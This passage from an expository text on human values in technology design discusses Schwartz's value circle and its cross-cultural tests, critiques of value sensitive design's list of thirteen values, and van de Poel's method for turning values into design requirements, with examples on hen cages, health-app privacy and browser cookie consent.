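3. They use a technique called multidimensional scaling to place the values as points on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. The map only approximates the correlations, and it has no fixed top or bottom.
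4. They compare the order of the points with the order that the theory predicts.

Schwartz predicts that values form a circle because they are organised by two intersecting conflicts: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) against self-transcendence (caring about others and nature). Neighbouring values blend into one another. Stimulation is close to hedonism, since both seek enjoyable experience. Hedonism and achievement both involve pleasing oneself, and achievement and power both bring social esteem. Power is close to security because people can use control to ward off threats. Next come conformity and tradition, which put social expectations before the self, and then benevolence, which also supports cooperation but out of real concern for others. Universalism extends that concern to everyone, and its tolerance of different ideas links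 it to self-direction, which completes the circle.

Subtracting each person's average makes some negative correlations unavoidable. Each person's nineteen scores then add up to zero, so if all the values vary equally, the average correlation between two of them must be −1/18. But this arithmetic does not determine which values are opposite each other. Schwartz and colleagues drew their 2012 maps without the subtraction, and most values still appeared in the predicted order.

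People can usually pursue neighbouring values in a single action. Someone who defies authority, for example, acts on self-direction and perhaps also on stimulation. Opposite values usually conflict. Defying authority goes against conformity, and a person intent on achievement may not stop to help a colleague, which goes against benevolence. Opposite values can still coexist. The same person can be ambitious at work and generous at home, and a banking app can be safe and still offer something new. The circle also does not sort people into types. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value.

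The circle also predicts how attitudes relate to values. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As Schwartz expected, people who valued conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and those who valued universalism and hedonism tended to agree more.

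### Where the circle fits poorly

The 2012 test of the nineteen values covered 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. It confirmed that most of the values were distinguishable, but benevolence and universalism were in the reverse of their expected order in all 15 samples, though only partly in three. The samples were far from representative. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were university students, and in Turkey the researchers approached students in cafeterias.

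Schwartz and Cieciuch then analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, collected between 2017 and 2020. On the combined map, all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. Their list already swaps benevolence and universalism, so the match seems to support a corrected prediction rather than the original one.

The separate groups fitted less well than the combined map. All 49 groups closely resembled the overall pattern on one of the map's two dimensions, but only 40 did on the other, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. In 27 groups, achievement and the two power values failed at least one test of whether respondents told them apart. The fit tended to be worse in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity have less use for fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest. Humility was the hardest value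 to measure, with acceptably consistent answers to its three questions in only four groups.

In most groups, people ranked benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. But the questionnaire's average scores can't be fairly compared between countries, because people in different places may use the answer scale differently. A company therefore can't use them to show that its German customers care more about security than its Brazilian ones.

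Evidence from China is mixed. Wang and colleagues surveyed 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found the four broad groups of values in their expected positions relative to one another. However, dependability lay between self-enhancement and conservation instead of beside caring, and both kinds of security lay close to universalism. They attribute this to Chinese culture, in which, they say, success requires a reputation for integrity and people see their own safety as part of everyone's. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. People aged 51 to 60 matched the overall map badly, possibly because there were only 91 of them. Small samples may also explain why five of six Chinese samples fitted the circle poorly in an earlier reanalysis, since a later study of 10,652 Chinese students found a good fit.

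### Extracting values from text

Surveys can only find values that somebody thought to ask about. Researchers can instead start with what people write. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) converted texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They clustered similar texts, had a language model summarise typical examples from each cluster, and removed duplicates and clusters with too few texts. This left 274 recurring situations, such as helping others or restricting someone's freedom.

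The number of situations depends on how readily the researchers chose to merge clusters. The texts came from collections that earlier researchers had built around existing theories, including Schwartz's, so the clusters can hardly be independent of those theories. Ordinary documents from the setting in question would be a better starting point for finding values that existing lists omit. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes work by Liscio and colleagues that uses text to identify the values of a specific context. The result still leaves out people who write little or whose words are not collected.

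### Criteria for comparing lists

Lists can be compared by their purpose, grounding, coverage, distinctness, level of abstraction, structure and the agreement between people who apply them.

A list's purpose comes first because it affects how much the other criteria matter. A list meant as a reminder, like the thirteen design values, can tolerate some overlap between entries. Schwartz wanted to measure and explain people's priorities, which requires separable values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) wanted to adapt a model's advice to individual users. They chose Schwartz's values for their clear definitions, known conflicts and ready-made questionnaire.

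How a list should be grounded depends on which sense of "value" it uses. Van de Poel distinguishes two: what people consider important, and what they have reason to consider important. Schwartz's list uses the first sense, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that its values are not inherently good or bad. The thirteen design values are closer to the second sense, so that list needs the support of a moral argument as well as survey results.

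Nobody can prove that a list covers everything. Researchers in 18 countries added locally important values to Schwartz's survey and assigned each one in advance to one of his ten values. The additions correlated with the values they had been assigned to, and no new value emerged. This is some evidence that the ten are complete, but it is limited because almost any new item on a continuous circle will fall near an existing value. The position of health varied so much between countries that Schwartz and colleagues thought it might be a separate value. De Wet and colleagues checked Schwartz's list against Rokeach's by giving both surveys, without Rokeach's "salvation", to 453 students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa. Six of Rokeach's values did not fit the 21-question version of Schwartz's survey. Longer versions include all six, so the gap is probably in the short questionnaire rather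 than the theory.

How many values can be told apart depends on how they are measured. In the European Social Survey, the short version separates only seven of the ten values. But a list with fewer categories is not always easier to measure. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compares Schwartz's nineteen values with a rival theory's six types of value. On a scale where 1 means that people answer all the questions about a value perfectly consistently, the nineteen scored between 0.59 and 0.87 and the six between 0.56 and 0.69.

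A more abstract list applies to more situations but gives less guidance in each. Tzeng and Dignum imagine a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. Supporters and opponents of the factory can both appeal to the good of the community. Specific entries such as informed consent are harder to use on both sides of an argument, but they are irrelevant to many products.

Lists also differ in structure. The thirteen design values form a flat list, Rokeach's are in two separate columns, and Schwartz's are arranged in a circle that researchers can divide into four, ten or nineteen parts. A structure like the circle, if accurate, gives a design team information that a flat list cannot. For example, a team can see from Schwartz's circle that a feature promoting novelty may bother people who value tradition.

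Finally, two people who sort the same material by the same list should mostly choose the same labels. Language models now do some of this sorting. Kim and colleagues had seven models vote on each text, and accepted a label if at least five agreed or if it led by two votes. They also asked several models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed one of Schwartz's values, and for 48% of the texts the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, disagreement fell to 29%. Vague definitions may explain some of the disagreement, but the drop suggests that the way of asking matters too. Coders with the same background can also make the same mistake, so agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

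### The thirteen design values beside Schwartz's ten

The table below matches each design value with the closest of Schwartz's ten, going by the definitions.

| Design value | Closest of Schwartz's ten | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Benevolence, universalism, security | Partly: Schwartz divides welfare by whose it is |
| Ownership and property | None | Power includes a desire for wealth, but not a right to keep what one has |
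| Privacy | Self-direction, security | Partly: both can be reasons for wanting privacy |
| Freedom from bias | Universalism | Well: universalism includes equality and justice |
| Universal usability | Universalism | Partly: it applies equality to one kind of product |
| Trust | Benevolence | Partly: benevolence covers being dependable within one's own group |
| Autonomy | Self-direction | Well |
| Informed consent | None | Self-direction gives a reason for it |
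| Accountability | None | No value concerns tracing who did what |
| Courtesy | Conformity | Well: Schwartz's survey counts politeness here |
| Identity | None | Tradition and self-direction can each be part of it |
| Calmness | Security | Partly: security includes harmony and stability of the self |
| Environmental sustainability | Universalism | Well: universalism includes protecting nature |

Informed consent, accountability and ownership have no counterpart in Schwartz's list because they govern dealings between people, whereas his values are goals that guide a person's own life. Consent requires someone who asks and someone who can refuse. In the design list, accountability is a property of systems. Ownership gives a woman a right to her bicycle even if she does not care about wealth. A survey of motives could therefore miss all three even if everyone answered honestly.

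Conversely, five of Schwartz's ten values are missing from the design list: hedonism, power, tradition, stimulation and achievement. All but tradition are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and involve pursuing pleasure, excitement, success or control for oneself. The design list is mostly about what people owe to each other. Designers hardly need reminding of hedonism, because companies already have commercial reasons to make products enjoyable, although some pleasures count towards psychological welfare. An ethical list would more often restrain power than support it, since one person's control over others comes at their expense.

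The absence of tradition from Friedman and colleagues' list of thirteen values is harder to defend. They looked for values with a moral claim on everyone, while a tradition mainly binds the people who belong to it. Suppose a hospital buys software that draws up staff rotas and repeatedly schedules some nurses on their religious holidays. A team working through the thirteen values might notice the problem under identity or freedom from bias. A team using Schwartz's list, which includes tradition, would be more likely to ask about religious holidays, but it would need the design list as a reminder that the nurses should be able to find out who set the rules.

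Some of these matches are debatable. Another reader might put calmness under hedonism, because peace of mind is pleasant, or leave trust without a match, because users of technology mostly have to trust strangers. Two people could fill in the table separately and discuss the rows where they differ, which would probably reveal the vaguest definitions.

### Sorting software engineering papers by Schwartz's values

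*A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (2019) classified 1,350 papers published from 2015 to 2018, using the 58 specific values that make up Schwartz's broader ones. The researchers judged 1,105 of the papers, or 82%, not relevant to human values. The other 245 covered only 23 of the 58 values, most often "helpful".

The researchers conclude that software engineering research largely neglects values. The result supports this, but the percentage depends on how readily the coders counted a paper as relevant. They also call Schwartz's scheme appropriate but not ideal, probably because the words mean different things in social science and in software engineering. For example, "helpful" belongs to benevolence, which concerns people one is often in personal contact with, but software developers seldom meet their users. Papers on consent forms or audit logs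 would also be hard to place, since none of Schwartz's ten values matches informed consent or accountability.

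## Whether designers should start from a list

Designers can work top-down, by starting with a list and looking for each of its values in their project, or bottom-up, by starting with the people and the setting and naming the values afterwards. Friedman and colleagues advise teams to write down benefits and harms before they turn to the table of thirteen values, but much of the research doesn't follow that order. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviews 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI systems. In those studies, most of the thirteen values came more often from the literature or the researchers' own moral outlook than from stakeholders.

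### The case for a list

Different engineers tend to forget the same values. Software teams usually concentrate on technical and economic values such as efficiency and ease of use, and even researchers who specialise in values have gaps. Among the 37 AI studies, 17 dealt with autonomy and 15 with privacy, but none dealt with universal usability, although the systems included chatbots, voice assistants and digital health tools that some people would struggle to use. The researchers presumably knew the table, so a list doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. But a team that had gone through it entry by entry would at least have had to say why universal usability didn't matter in its case.

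A list can also help people communicate. *Developing Tools to Counteract and Prevent Suicide Bomber Incidents* describes a project called SUBCOP, which looked for its main values in workshops with the people who would use the tools. The paper recommends an ethics checklist as a memory aid that a team can adapt to its project. It also notes that working through a checklist can expose misunderstandings about what the terms mean.

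The same project shows why workshops may not be enough. Such tools could seriously affect someone wrongly suspected of carrying a bomb, but nobody can know in advance who that person will be and invite them to a workshop. Small children, people who avoid a technology altogether and people not yet born are also hard or impossible to interview. Studies with stakeholders are expensive, and Cociancig and Heuer found that these studies often rely on small and possibly biased samples. A list entry such as "freedom from bias" gives the team a reason to ask about the people who are missing, though someone still has to work out what those people would say.

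Finally, researchers can compare projects that use the same headings. Cociancig and Heuer could count how often AI studies dealt with privacy because they had a list of thirteen values. Such counts show which values researchers paid attention to, but give little evidence of how well they protected them. A single heading can also cover different problems. "Teen autonomy", the subject of one study, and an adult patient's choice of treatment both count as autonomy, although the first raises questions about parents that hardly arise in the second.

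### Finding what the list already names

In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued that value sensitive design could make designers less sensitive to values. They objected that the method classified values in advance, gave too little guidance on empirical tools, and put the stages of design in an unhelpful order. A designer who has just read a list of thirteen values will tend to hear those thirteen in whatever people say. If a homeless man says he keeps his phone off to save the battery for a call about a job, the designer may record this as "universal usability" and miss his fear of losing the chance.

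They illustrated an alternative with three case studies that used photo-elicitation interviews, in which participants typically photograph their surroundings and then explain to the researcher what each picture shows and why they took it. One study was with homeless people, whom the method suits well because designers rarely share their circumstances and may not know what to ask. Participants choose what to photograph, so the conversation starts from something in their lives and the researcher's categories come in later. Le Dantec had earlier published work on how homeless people see technology, titled *Designs on Dignity*, and dignity is not among the thirteen values.

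Researchers still influence the results when they use photographs, because they decide who gets a camera, which pictures to discuss and what to call the value behind an answer. Case studies like these can show that photographs bring out local concerns, but not how many of those concerns a team with a list would have missed. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same problem to several teams and let only some of them see the list first.

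The AI studies offer indirect and mixed evidence. Knowing the list of thirteen values did not stop researchers from noticing others. Safety appeared in three of four studies of transport, transparency appeared in four of five studies of public services, and other studies added justice and reliability. But most of these additions are standard terms in AI ethics, which the researchers could have taken from another document. The additions therefore do little to address Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche's worry about values that no document names.

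Friedman's group has since done more to address the shortage of tools. In 2017 it surveyed fourteen methods, including ethnographically informed inquiry and a deck of prompts called Envisioning Cards. A team can use several of these methods without consulting the table.

### Whether some values are universal

A list made in Seattle is more useful in Nairobi if people in both cities hold the values on it. Friedman and colleagues argued in 2006 that some values, though not all, are universal, and used privacy in an Inuit igloo as their example.

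1. Societies have practices that look different but serve a similar purpose. Conventions among people sharing an igloo and separate rooms in a Western house both limit what others see and hear.
2. Practices that serve the same purpose express the same value.
3. For certain values, researchers find such practices in every society they study.
4. People everywhere therefore hold those values, although the values take different forms.

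The examples support step 1 well enough. Step 3 is a matter for anthropologists, who can never study every society but can make exceptions look unlikely. Step 2 is the hardest, because the researcher decides how to describe the purpose. The igloo conventions might protect privacy, but they might also be good manners, or a way of keeping the peace in a cramped space. Courtesy and calmness are both on the list of thirteen, so an observer looking for privacy could count the practice as evidence for it, while another could count the same practice as evidence for courtesy.

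Describing values more abstractly produces more agreement between cultures, but perhaps only by leaving out whatever people disagree about. In some homes, for example, privacy means that parents don't read their daughter's messages. In others, it means that neighbours don't learn the family's business, while parents may read whatever they like. Both groups would agree that privacy matters, but the developer of a family messaging app would still not know whether to give parents access by default.

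Even as an abstract value, privacy rules out some designs. Both groups would object if the company published the messages, so that design is unacceptable in either home. A team could test any entry on a list by trying to name a design that the value would forbid in every community the product is meant for. If the team can't think of one, the entry is only a heading for questions. It is still useful to be reminded to ask what parents in a particular community may know about their children, but the answer has to come from the families.

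Universal agreement would not make a value morally sound either. People in many societies favour their relatives over strangers, but a designer of hiring software should not support this preference merely because it is common. Schwartz's surveys also cannot show that a value is morally sound, because they concern only what motivates people.

Borning, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, later criticised its position. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) wrote that the method "overclaims" in its theory and sometimes in its presentation, and that this discouraged people from adopting it and adapting it to their own purposes. This is plausible, because a researcher who doubts that her community shares the thirteen values may reject the whole method, even though she could analyse stakeholders without assuming that it does.

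They proposed four changes. Two would moderate the theory's position on universal values and put lists of values into context. For example, the table of thirteen could include a note on who drew it up, for what kind of technology and from which moral traditions. The other two would have researchers include more of the participants' own voices when they write up their projects and explain more clearly who the researchers are. If readers know that a company's staff chose the values in a report about the company's product, they can take that into account when judging the choice.

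Cociancig and Heuer trace a change in Friedman's position, from a loosely worded openness to universal values in 2003 to the firm claim of 2006. By 2019, Friedman and Hendry wrote in *Value Sensitive Design* that the method "does not articulate a definitive answer" on the question. This concession makes the list only slightly less useful, because a reminder to think about privacy can help in one country whether or not every other country cares about privacy. But a designer can no longer defend an entry by saying that everyone holds the value, and has to find some other reason for including it.

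### Telling a moral value from a wish

In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits looked for such reasons and found none. She argued that value sensitive design has no method for distinguishing moral values from the preferences, wishes and whims of the people involved. She also warned that researchers who draw moral conclusions from interviews risk a naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what ought to be done from what people happen to value.

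Suppose the residents of a block of flats are choosing an entry system. In interviews they ask for protection from burglars, a stylish lobby, and a lift that delivery riders can't use. A designer who builds all three has treated a need for safety, a matter of taste and possibly a prejudice the same way. Counting how many residents make each request doesn't help, since a majority may share the prejudice. The designer needs a moral reason to treat the requests differently, and Manders-Huits thought this reason had to come from an ethical theory.

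Friedman and Hendry reply that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", and that researchers can adapt the method more easily if it doesn't commit them to one theory. This explains why the method as a whole takes no side, but it doesn't tell the designer what to do about the lift. A team could accept that philosophers disagree and still state which principles it used, so that others could challenge them. Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009), in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, had already described two attempts to bring ethics into technical design teams. According to the review *Ethics and Values in Design*, the difficulties included competing values, uncertainty over the role of a team's advocate for values, and justifying the chosen set of values. Manders-Huits and Zimmer recommended that a project state its moral standpoint.

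Only two of the 37 AI studies took their values from an explicit theory, one about rational autonomy and the other about meaningful human control over machines. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a paper on assistive technology for older people, repeats the complaint that value sensitive design is poorly equipped to separate defensible ethical values from what users would like.

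*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* responds to the challenge by combining the method with Martha Nussbaum's theory of capabilities, which asks what people are able to do and to be. By that standard, an entry system that makes it harder for riders to earn a living matters far more than an ugly lobby, because it limits what they are able to do. Nussbaum presents her theory as a list of ten central capabilities, so a designer who turns to a theory to avoid an arbitrary list may still end up with a list, although one supported by an argument.

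Manders-Huits's objection is therefore at least as serious for teams that work only from interviews. Residents can ask for anything in an interview, whereas somebody chose the entries on the list of thirteen for their moral importance. With the list, the designer could treat burglary as a matter of human welfare and notice that the rule about the lift might conflict with freedom from bias. But the designer still has to explain to the residents what is wrong with making riders climb the stairs. Just citing the list is an appeal to authority, and *Capability Sensitive Design* names unfounded moral authority as one of the method's main problems.

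### Whether people can report their values

Critics of lists often recommend instead asking people what they value. This assumes that people know their values and will tell an interviewer what they are. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) uses discursive psychology to question that assumption. Discursive psychology studies what people accomplish by talking, such as justifying themselves or deflecting blame, and does not treat their words as reports of what is in their minds.

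The researcher analysed interviews with designers about how values influenced their work. Many instead explained where their values came from, and had difficulty describing how those values affected particular decisions. The researcher concludes that such answers may be more about managing how one appears in the conversation than revealing a mental state. In related material, a vehicle designer who was asked how he came to work on sustainability said that he didn't really like cars, and recalled riding his bike as a boy in Yorkshire. His story makes his concern seem long-standing and reasonable, and puts some distance between him and his industry. In it, he doesn't identify which parts of a vehicle he designed differently because of that concern.

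*Navigating expectations for sustainable product design*, a doctoral study on the same subject, drew on seven recorded panel discussions and sixteen interviews from 2020 with sustainability-focused product designers from several countries. People like these have unusually strong reasons to present themselves well when asked about sustainability, whereas a nurse asked about a new rota system may be less concerned about their image.

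The findings are also consistent with values having real effects. People are often bad at explaining their own decisions, so a designer who can't say how a concern for nature shaped a product may still have chosen a different material because of it. But the study does undermine the plan of asking people for their values and copying down the answers. Questions about a specific feature probably work better, as they did with the older person who didn't want family to see visitors on video.

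If anything, this makes lists more useful, because it weakens the main alternative. But it also applies to questionnaires made from lists, where respondents can just as easily choose answers that make them look considerate.

### Looking for values with three moral theories

Moral philosophy might help designers find values without a list and without relying entirely on interviews. Bednar and Spiekermann tested this in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, using the same three products as Bednar's comparison with product roadmaps. The participants were 71 master's students of information systems, trained in both business and computing. Of these, 24 worked individually on the smart teddy bear and 12 on the bike courier app, both fictitious products. The other 35 worked in pairs on the telemedicine platform, a real product from a local start-up.

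After an introduction to the three theories, the students applied them in a fixed order. They described each effect they could think of and named the value it affected. Two coders then sorted the answers into instrumental values (good as means to something else), intrinsic values (good in themselves) and virtues.

| Theory | Question for the students, in brief | Ideas about values or virtues | What the ideas were mostly about |
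|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What could follow for stakeholders if many people used the product? | 583 | Instrumental values (47.3%) and intrinsic values (46.7%) |
| Virtue ethics | Which virtues or vices could it encourage in them? | 386 | Virtues (66.3%) |
| Deontology | Which of your own maxims, fit to be a universal law, would it support or harm? | 295 | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |

The 1,264 ideas covered 113 different values and virtues. Utilitarianism produced nearly twice as many ideas as deontology, but the three theories led to similar numbers of different values, with 78 from utilitarianism, 74 from deontology and 79 from virtue ethics. Which values came up depended on the theory. Virtue ethics led to 44 of the 47 virtues, including the courage that a child might lose by always having a digital companion. Deontology drew attention to equality and freedom, which were often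 missing from the other two analyses.

The students always used deontology last, so it might have yielded the fewest ideas because they were tired. Two pilot studies make this less likely, because deontology also yielded the fewest ideas when it came second and when separate groups each used only one theory.

Bednar and Spiekermann compared the results with eleven values that an earlier review had found across 84 documents on AI ethics. The students had covered all eleven for each product, with two exceptions, and had found many more. Bednar and Spiekermann take this as evidence against relying on lists. But the students would have caught both omissions if they had briefly checked the list. Nobody working on the telemedicine platform mentioned environmental sustainability, and nobody working on the teddy bear mentioned transparency, although a toy that talks with small children raises obvious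 questions about what it records and who can listen.

The students also favoured values that were already popular. More than half of them brought up privacy when using deontology, and some presented efficiency as a moral maxim. About half of all the ideas concerned the well-being or development of individuals, and only 10.5% concerned purely social values. The paper's appendix shows that a quarter of the students in both the teddy bear and the courier groups named environmental protection, so its description of environmental values as almost completely absent seems too strong. However, students named almost no environmental values when using virtue ethics or deontology.

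No group worked from a list, so the experiment can't show whether theories work better than lists, or whether people do better with both. The participants were students, all the theories were Western, and most of the numbers measure how many ideas people had, not how good they were. The experiment also doesn't meet Manders-Huits's demand. The students used the theories to come up with values, and when they named efficiency as a maxim, the procedure didn't require them to defend it. To separate moral values from wishes, they would have had to review their answers and argue about which ones to keep.

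### Using a list without turning it into a checklist

Some of these objections concern how people use a list. A team that ticks off thirteen entries and stops will miss any value not listed, as Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche feared. Teams also claim more than the list can support if they treat its entries as universal or morally settled. Friedman and Hendry present the list only as a starting point and ask for neither use. They also call it a "hard problem" that the method doesn't specialise in any value, technology or population, since each team must work out which theory and methods suit its case.

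Some problems remain however carefully a team uses a list. Whoever writes a list chooses its entries from their own point of view, and its users can't discover what is missing by studying it. Filing a remark under one of thirteen headings also loses detail, such as the humiliation of a homeless person who is stared at in a library. But interview notes need headings too, and whoever makes up the headings brings similar blind spots.

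Designers can limit the damage by turning to the list only after hearing people's concerns. A team building a booking system for a homeless shelter might begin with photographs and conversations, and write down those concerns in people's own words. It would then go through the thirteen values and, for each one nobody had raised, either note why it doesn't apply or find someone to ask. Accountability, for instance, might not have come up, because people who need a bed tonight are unlikely to mention audit logs, but they will want to know who turned them away and why. The team would keep the original wording next to the name of each value so that anyone could check whether the name fits.

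With this order, the team consults the list late, when changes are harder to make, so what they find there helps only if they are prepared to go back to earlier steps. In an earlier review of 17 projects outside AI, Winkler and Spiekermann found four that explicitly reported repeating any of their investigations. Cociancig and Heuer found one among their 37 AI studies.

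## Turning a value into design requirements

Once a team has decided which values matter, it still has to work out which properties the product must have. In 2013 van de Poel proposed his hierarchy of values, norms and design requirements as a tool for this step. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026), a paper on software architecture and the EU's Digital Markets Act, describes the step as still challenging and cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies considering it.

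### From value to norm to requirement

Designers begin with conceptualisation, which means defining a value in general terms. They can define privacy, for example, as control over one's personal data without knowing whether the data will come from a hospital or a bank. The next step, specification, depends on the setting. Designers work out what the value requires there, first as norms and then as design requirements, and they usually need expert knowledge to do this.

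Van de Poel gives biofuels as an example. The top-level value, sustainability, divides into justice between generations, justice within the present generation, and care for nature. One norm under justice within the present generation is to avoid raising food prices. This norm leads to two requirements, that the fuel crop be inedible and that it not compete with food for farmland. The second is necessary because replacing wheat with an inedible fuel crop reduces the food supply, just as selling wheat to a refinery does.

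Each norm derived from a value must be an appropriate response to that value, and the norms together must be a sufficient response. A biofuel policy that only kept food prices down would not be enough, because it would do nothing for forests. Each requirement derived from a norm must be more specific than the norm about where it applies, what it aims at or how to achieve that aim. Van de Poel also suggests checking whether meeting the requirements would count as respecting the value.

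Two competent engineers can start from the same value and reach different design requirements without either making a mistake, because no step from value to requirement is a deduction. The textbook *Designing for Values* illustrates this with the safety factor of a bridge. Engineers may decide that a bridge should hold five times its expected load, but the value of safety doesn't determine that number, and several different structures can satisfy the norm.

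There is a further gap between value and norm, because calling something good doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. An architect who values beauty might follow the rules of classicism or simply try to make a building pleasing to look at. Van de Poel treats both as norms that beauty could lead to.

Designers can also work upwards from a requirement by asking what it is for the sake of. The fuel crop should be inedible to keep food prices from rising, and this is a matter of justice because higher prices would harm poorer people alive today. Asking this about an existing product can reveal values that nobody wrote down, or a requirement that nobody can justify. The relation runs in one direction only, since designers choose an inedible crop for the sake of justice and not the reverse. Serving an important value also doesn't make a requirement a good one, so a crop chosen for the sake of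 justice can still be a bad choice.

The hierarchy can help people find out what they disagree about, even when they all name the same values. According to *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), it shows which values stakeholders think a technology should support and how they interpret each one in a particular setting. In *Contested Technologies and Design for Values*, Dignum, Correljé and colleagues (2015) studied the Dutch debate over shale gas and found that the conflict came from different interpretations of the same values rather than from conflicts between values, so a list of values alone would have made the two sides look closer than they were.

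### Hen housing

Battery cages succeeded by their designers' standard of economic efficiency, measured in eggs per hen and feed per egg. When critics demanded that cages also respect animal welfare, someone first had to define welfare for a hen. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, defined it by what hens need to do. This led to norms that a hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, somewhere to scratch and take dust baths, and a perch to rest on.

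Governments then set numerical requirements based on the norms. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture by van de Poel, gives the living space required under older cage rules. Each hen had to have at least 450 square centimetres of floor, and the cage had to be at least 40 centimetres high over at least 65% of its area.

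An inspector can check these figures with a tape measure, but measuring can't show whether 450 square centimetres, less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, is enough for a hen. Ethologists can say how much room a hen takes up when she turns round or stretches her wings. Someone still has to decide which of those movements she must be able to make, and how much extra farmers and shoppers should pay for the space.

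The institute's account also objects that the three levels leave out conceptualisation, and proposes adding it as a fourth. In the hen example, how welfare is conceived could change which housing rates better. If welfare means how a hen feels, researchers might measure it through signs of stress, and a nest would count only if hens suffered without one. A crowded barn with nests and perches could then rate worse than a quiet cage, though it would probably rate better under the ethologists' conception.

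A listener at the lecture raised a more basic objection, asking whether someone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the choice of what to design is morally important but said that the approach doesn't cover it. This is a serious limitation, because a team could justify every dimension of a cage by reference to welfare and never discuss whether to build it. The team could at least raise the matter by asking the upward question, "For the sake of what is there a cage?", and acknowledging that the answer is cheap eggs.

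Later cages included nests and perches, but people still disagree about whether they are good enough. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming says in *Higher welfare systems for laying hens*, its guide for food businesses, that no cage, barren or enriched, meets all of a hen's physical and behavioural needs. Swedish researchers concluded in the mid-1990s that nest boxes, perches and sand baths mattered more to hens than the type of housing, and that furnished cages and free-range systems could both meet their needs, according to *Production form*, a page from Sweden's public procurement agency, Upphandlingsmyndigheten.

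Both sides want hens to be able to behave like hens. They disagree about whether a nest, a perch and some sand in a cage are enough, or whether hens also need things they can't have in any cage. More research on hens could settle part of this disagreement, but it couldn't if one side cared only about the price of eggs.

### Three meanings of privacy in a health app

The conception of welfare affected which cages counted as humane. In software, the conception of a value can change almost the whole design. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of informational privacy and what each would mean for a health app.

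| Conception of privacy | What it means in general | What the app needs |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Other people do not know the information | As little personal data as the main functions allow, stored anonymously if possible and deleted after a time |
| Control | People decide what to share, with whom and for what purpose | An interface for making these choices and changing them later, and a database that keeps track of them |
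| Contextual integrity | Information goes only where the norms of its setting allow | Norms about sharing that the team establishes in advance, and data streams that the app can regulate to match |

The third conception comes from Helen Nissenbaum. Patients usually expect their doctor to see their medical records but would object if their boss saw the same records.

Suppose an employer offers staff a bonus for sharing their data from the app. If privacy means control, the app should send the data for anyone who understands the offer and freely accepts it. If it means contextual integrity, the app should refuse, because medical data don't belong with employers. An app designed for secrecy would have little to send because it would delete most of its data, but then a patient with diabetes couldn't use it to show her doctor a year of blood sugar readings.

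The designs can also conflict. The control design has to store people's choices in order to respect them, and a record that someone refused to share data with a fertility clinic is itself personal information. A team that adds features from all three columns without noticing this may strengthen privacy in one sense while weakening it in another.

Designers can easily choose one conception of a value without realising it. The Delft institute's account quotes an example from Nissenbaum, in which designers protect privacy in hospital records in a seemingly obvious way, by letting only authorised staff open each field. A critic suggests that only the patient should have access by default, if privacy means control over information about oneself. The account leaves open which approach is better.

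Van de Poel doesn't rank the conceptions either. A health app team might reasonably use contextual integrity for doctors and employers, since people already have firm expectations about both, and the control conception for newer practices, such as comparing results with strangers who have the same illness. Because a value can have several adequate specifications, designers can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values by specifying one of them differently.

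### Informed consent in a web browser

In the cookie project, the researchers defined a value, built working software based on the definition, and then returned to the definition. They had reason to think that websites were ignoring what users wanted. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2000 US Federal Trade Commission report that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll from the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

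The researchers split informed consent into its two words. "Informed" gave them two criteria and "consent" three.

- **Disclosure:** the user receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- **Comprehension:** the user interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the user's action.
- **Competence:** the user has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities needed to consent.
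- **Agreement:** the user has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

These criteria serve as norms. They are too general to program, but specific enough to reveal faults in a design. When the researchers audited Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer as they were in 1999, they found that both gave users some information about cookies but not about the harms and benefits of a particular cookie, which is a failure of disclosure. Internet Explorer made users who objected to third-party cookies decline them one at a time. This arguably weakened voluntariness, since refusing took much more effort than accepting. Neither browser alerted users when a site wanted to *use* a cookie, as opposed to storing one, or told them why, so users could hardly decide when to withdraw consent.

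Both browsers had added options for declining cookies over the five years, so an auditor who asked only whether they "supported consent" might have been satisfied. With separate criteria, the researchers could credit that improvement and still say what was missing.

They then built three mechanisms into the Mozilla browser. A sidebar showed cookies at the edge of users' vision, with third-party cookies in red and all others in green. Users could also get information about a cookie, or about cookies in general, when they needed it, and could manage a cookie by clicking on its entry. Each mechanism has a clear purpose. The colours, for instance, serve disclosure by helping people notice which cookies come from third parties.

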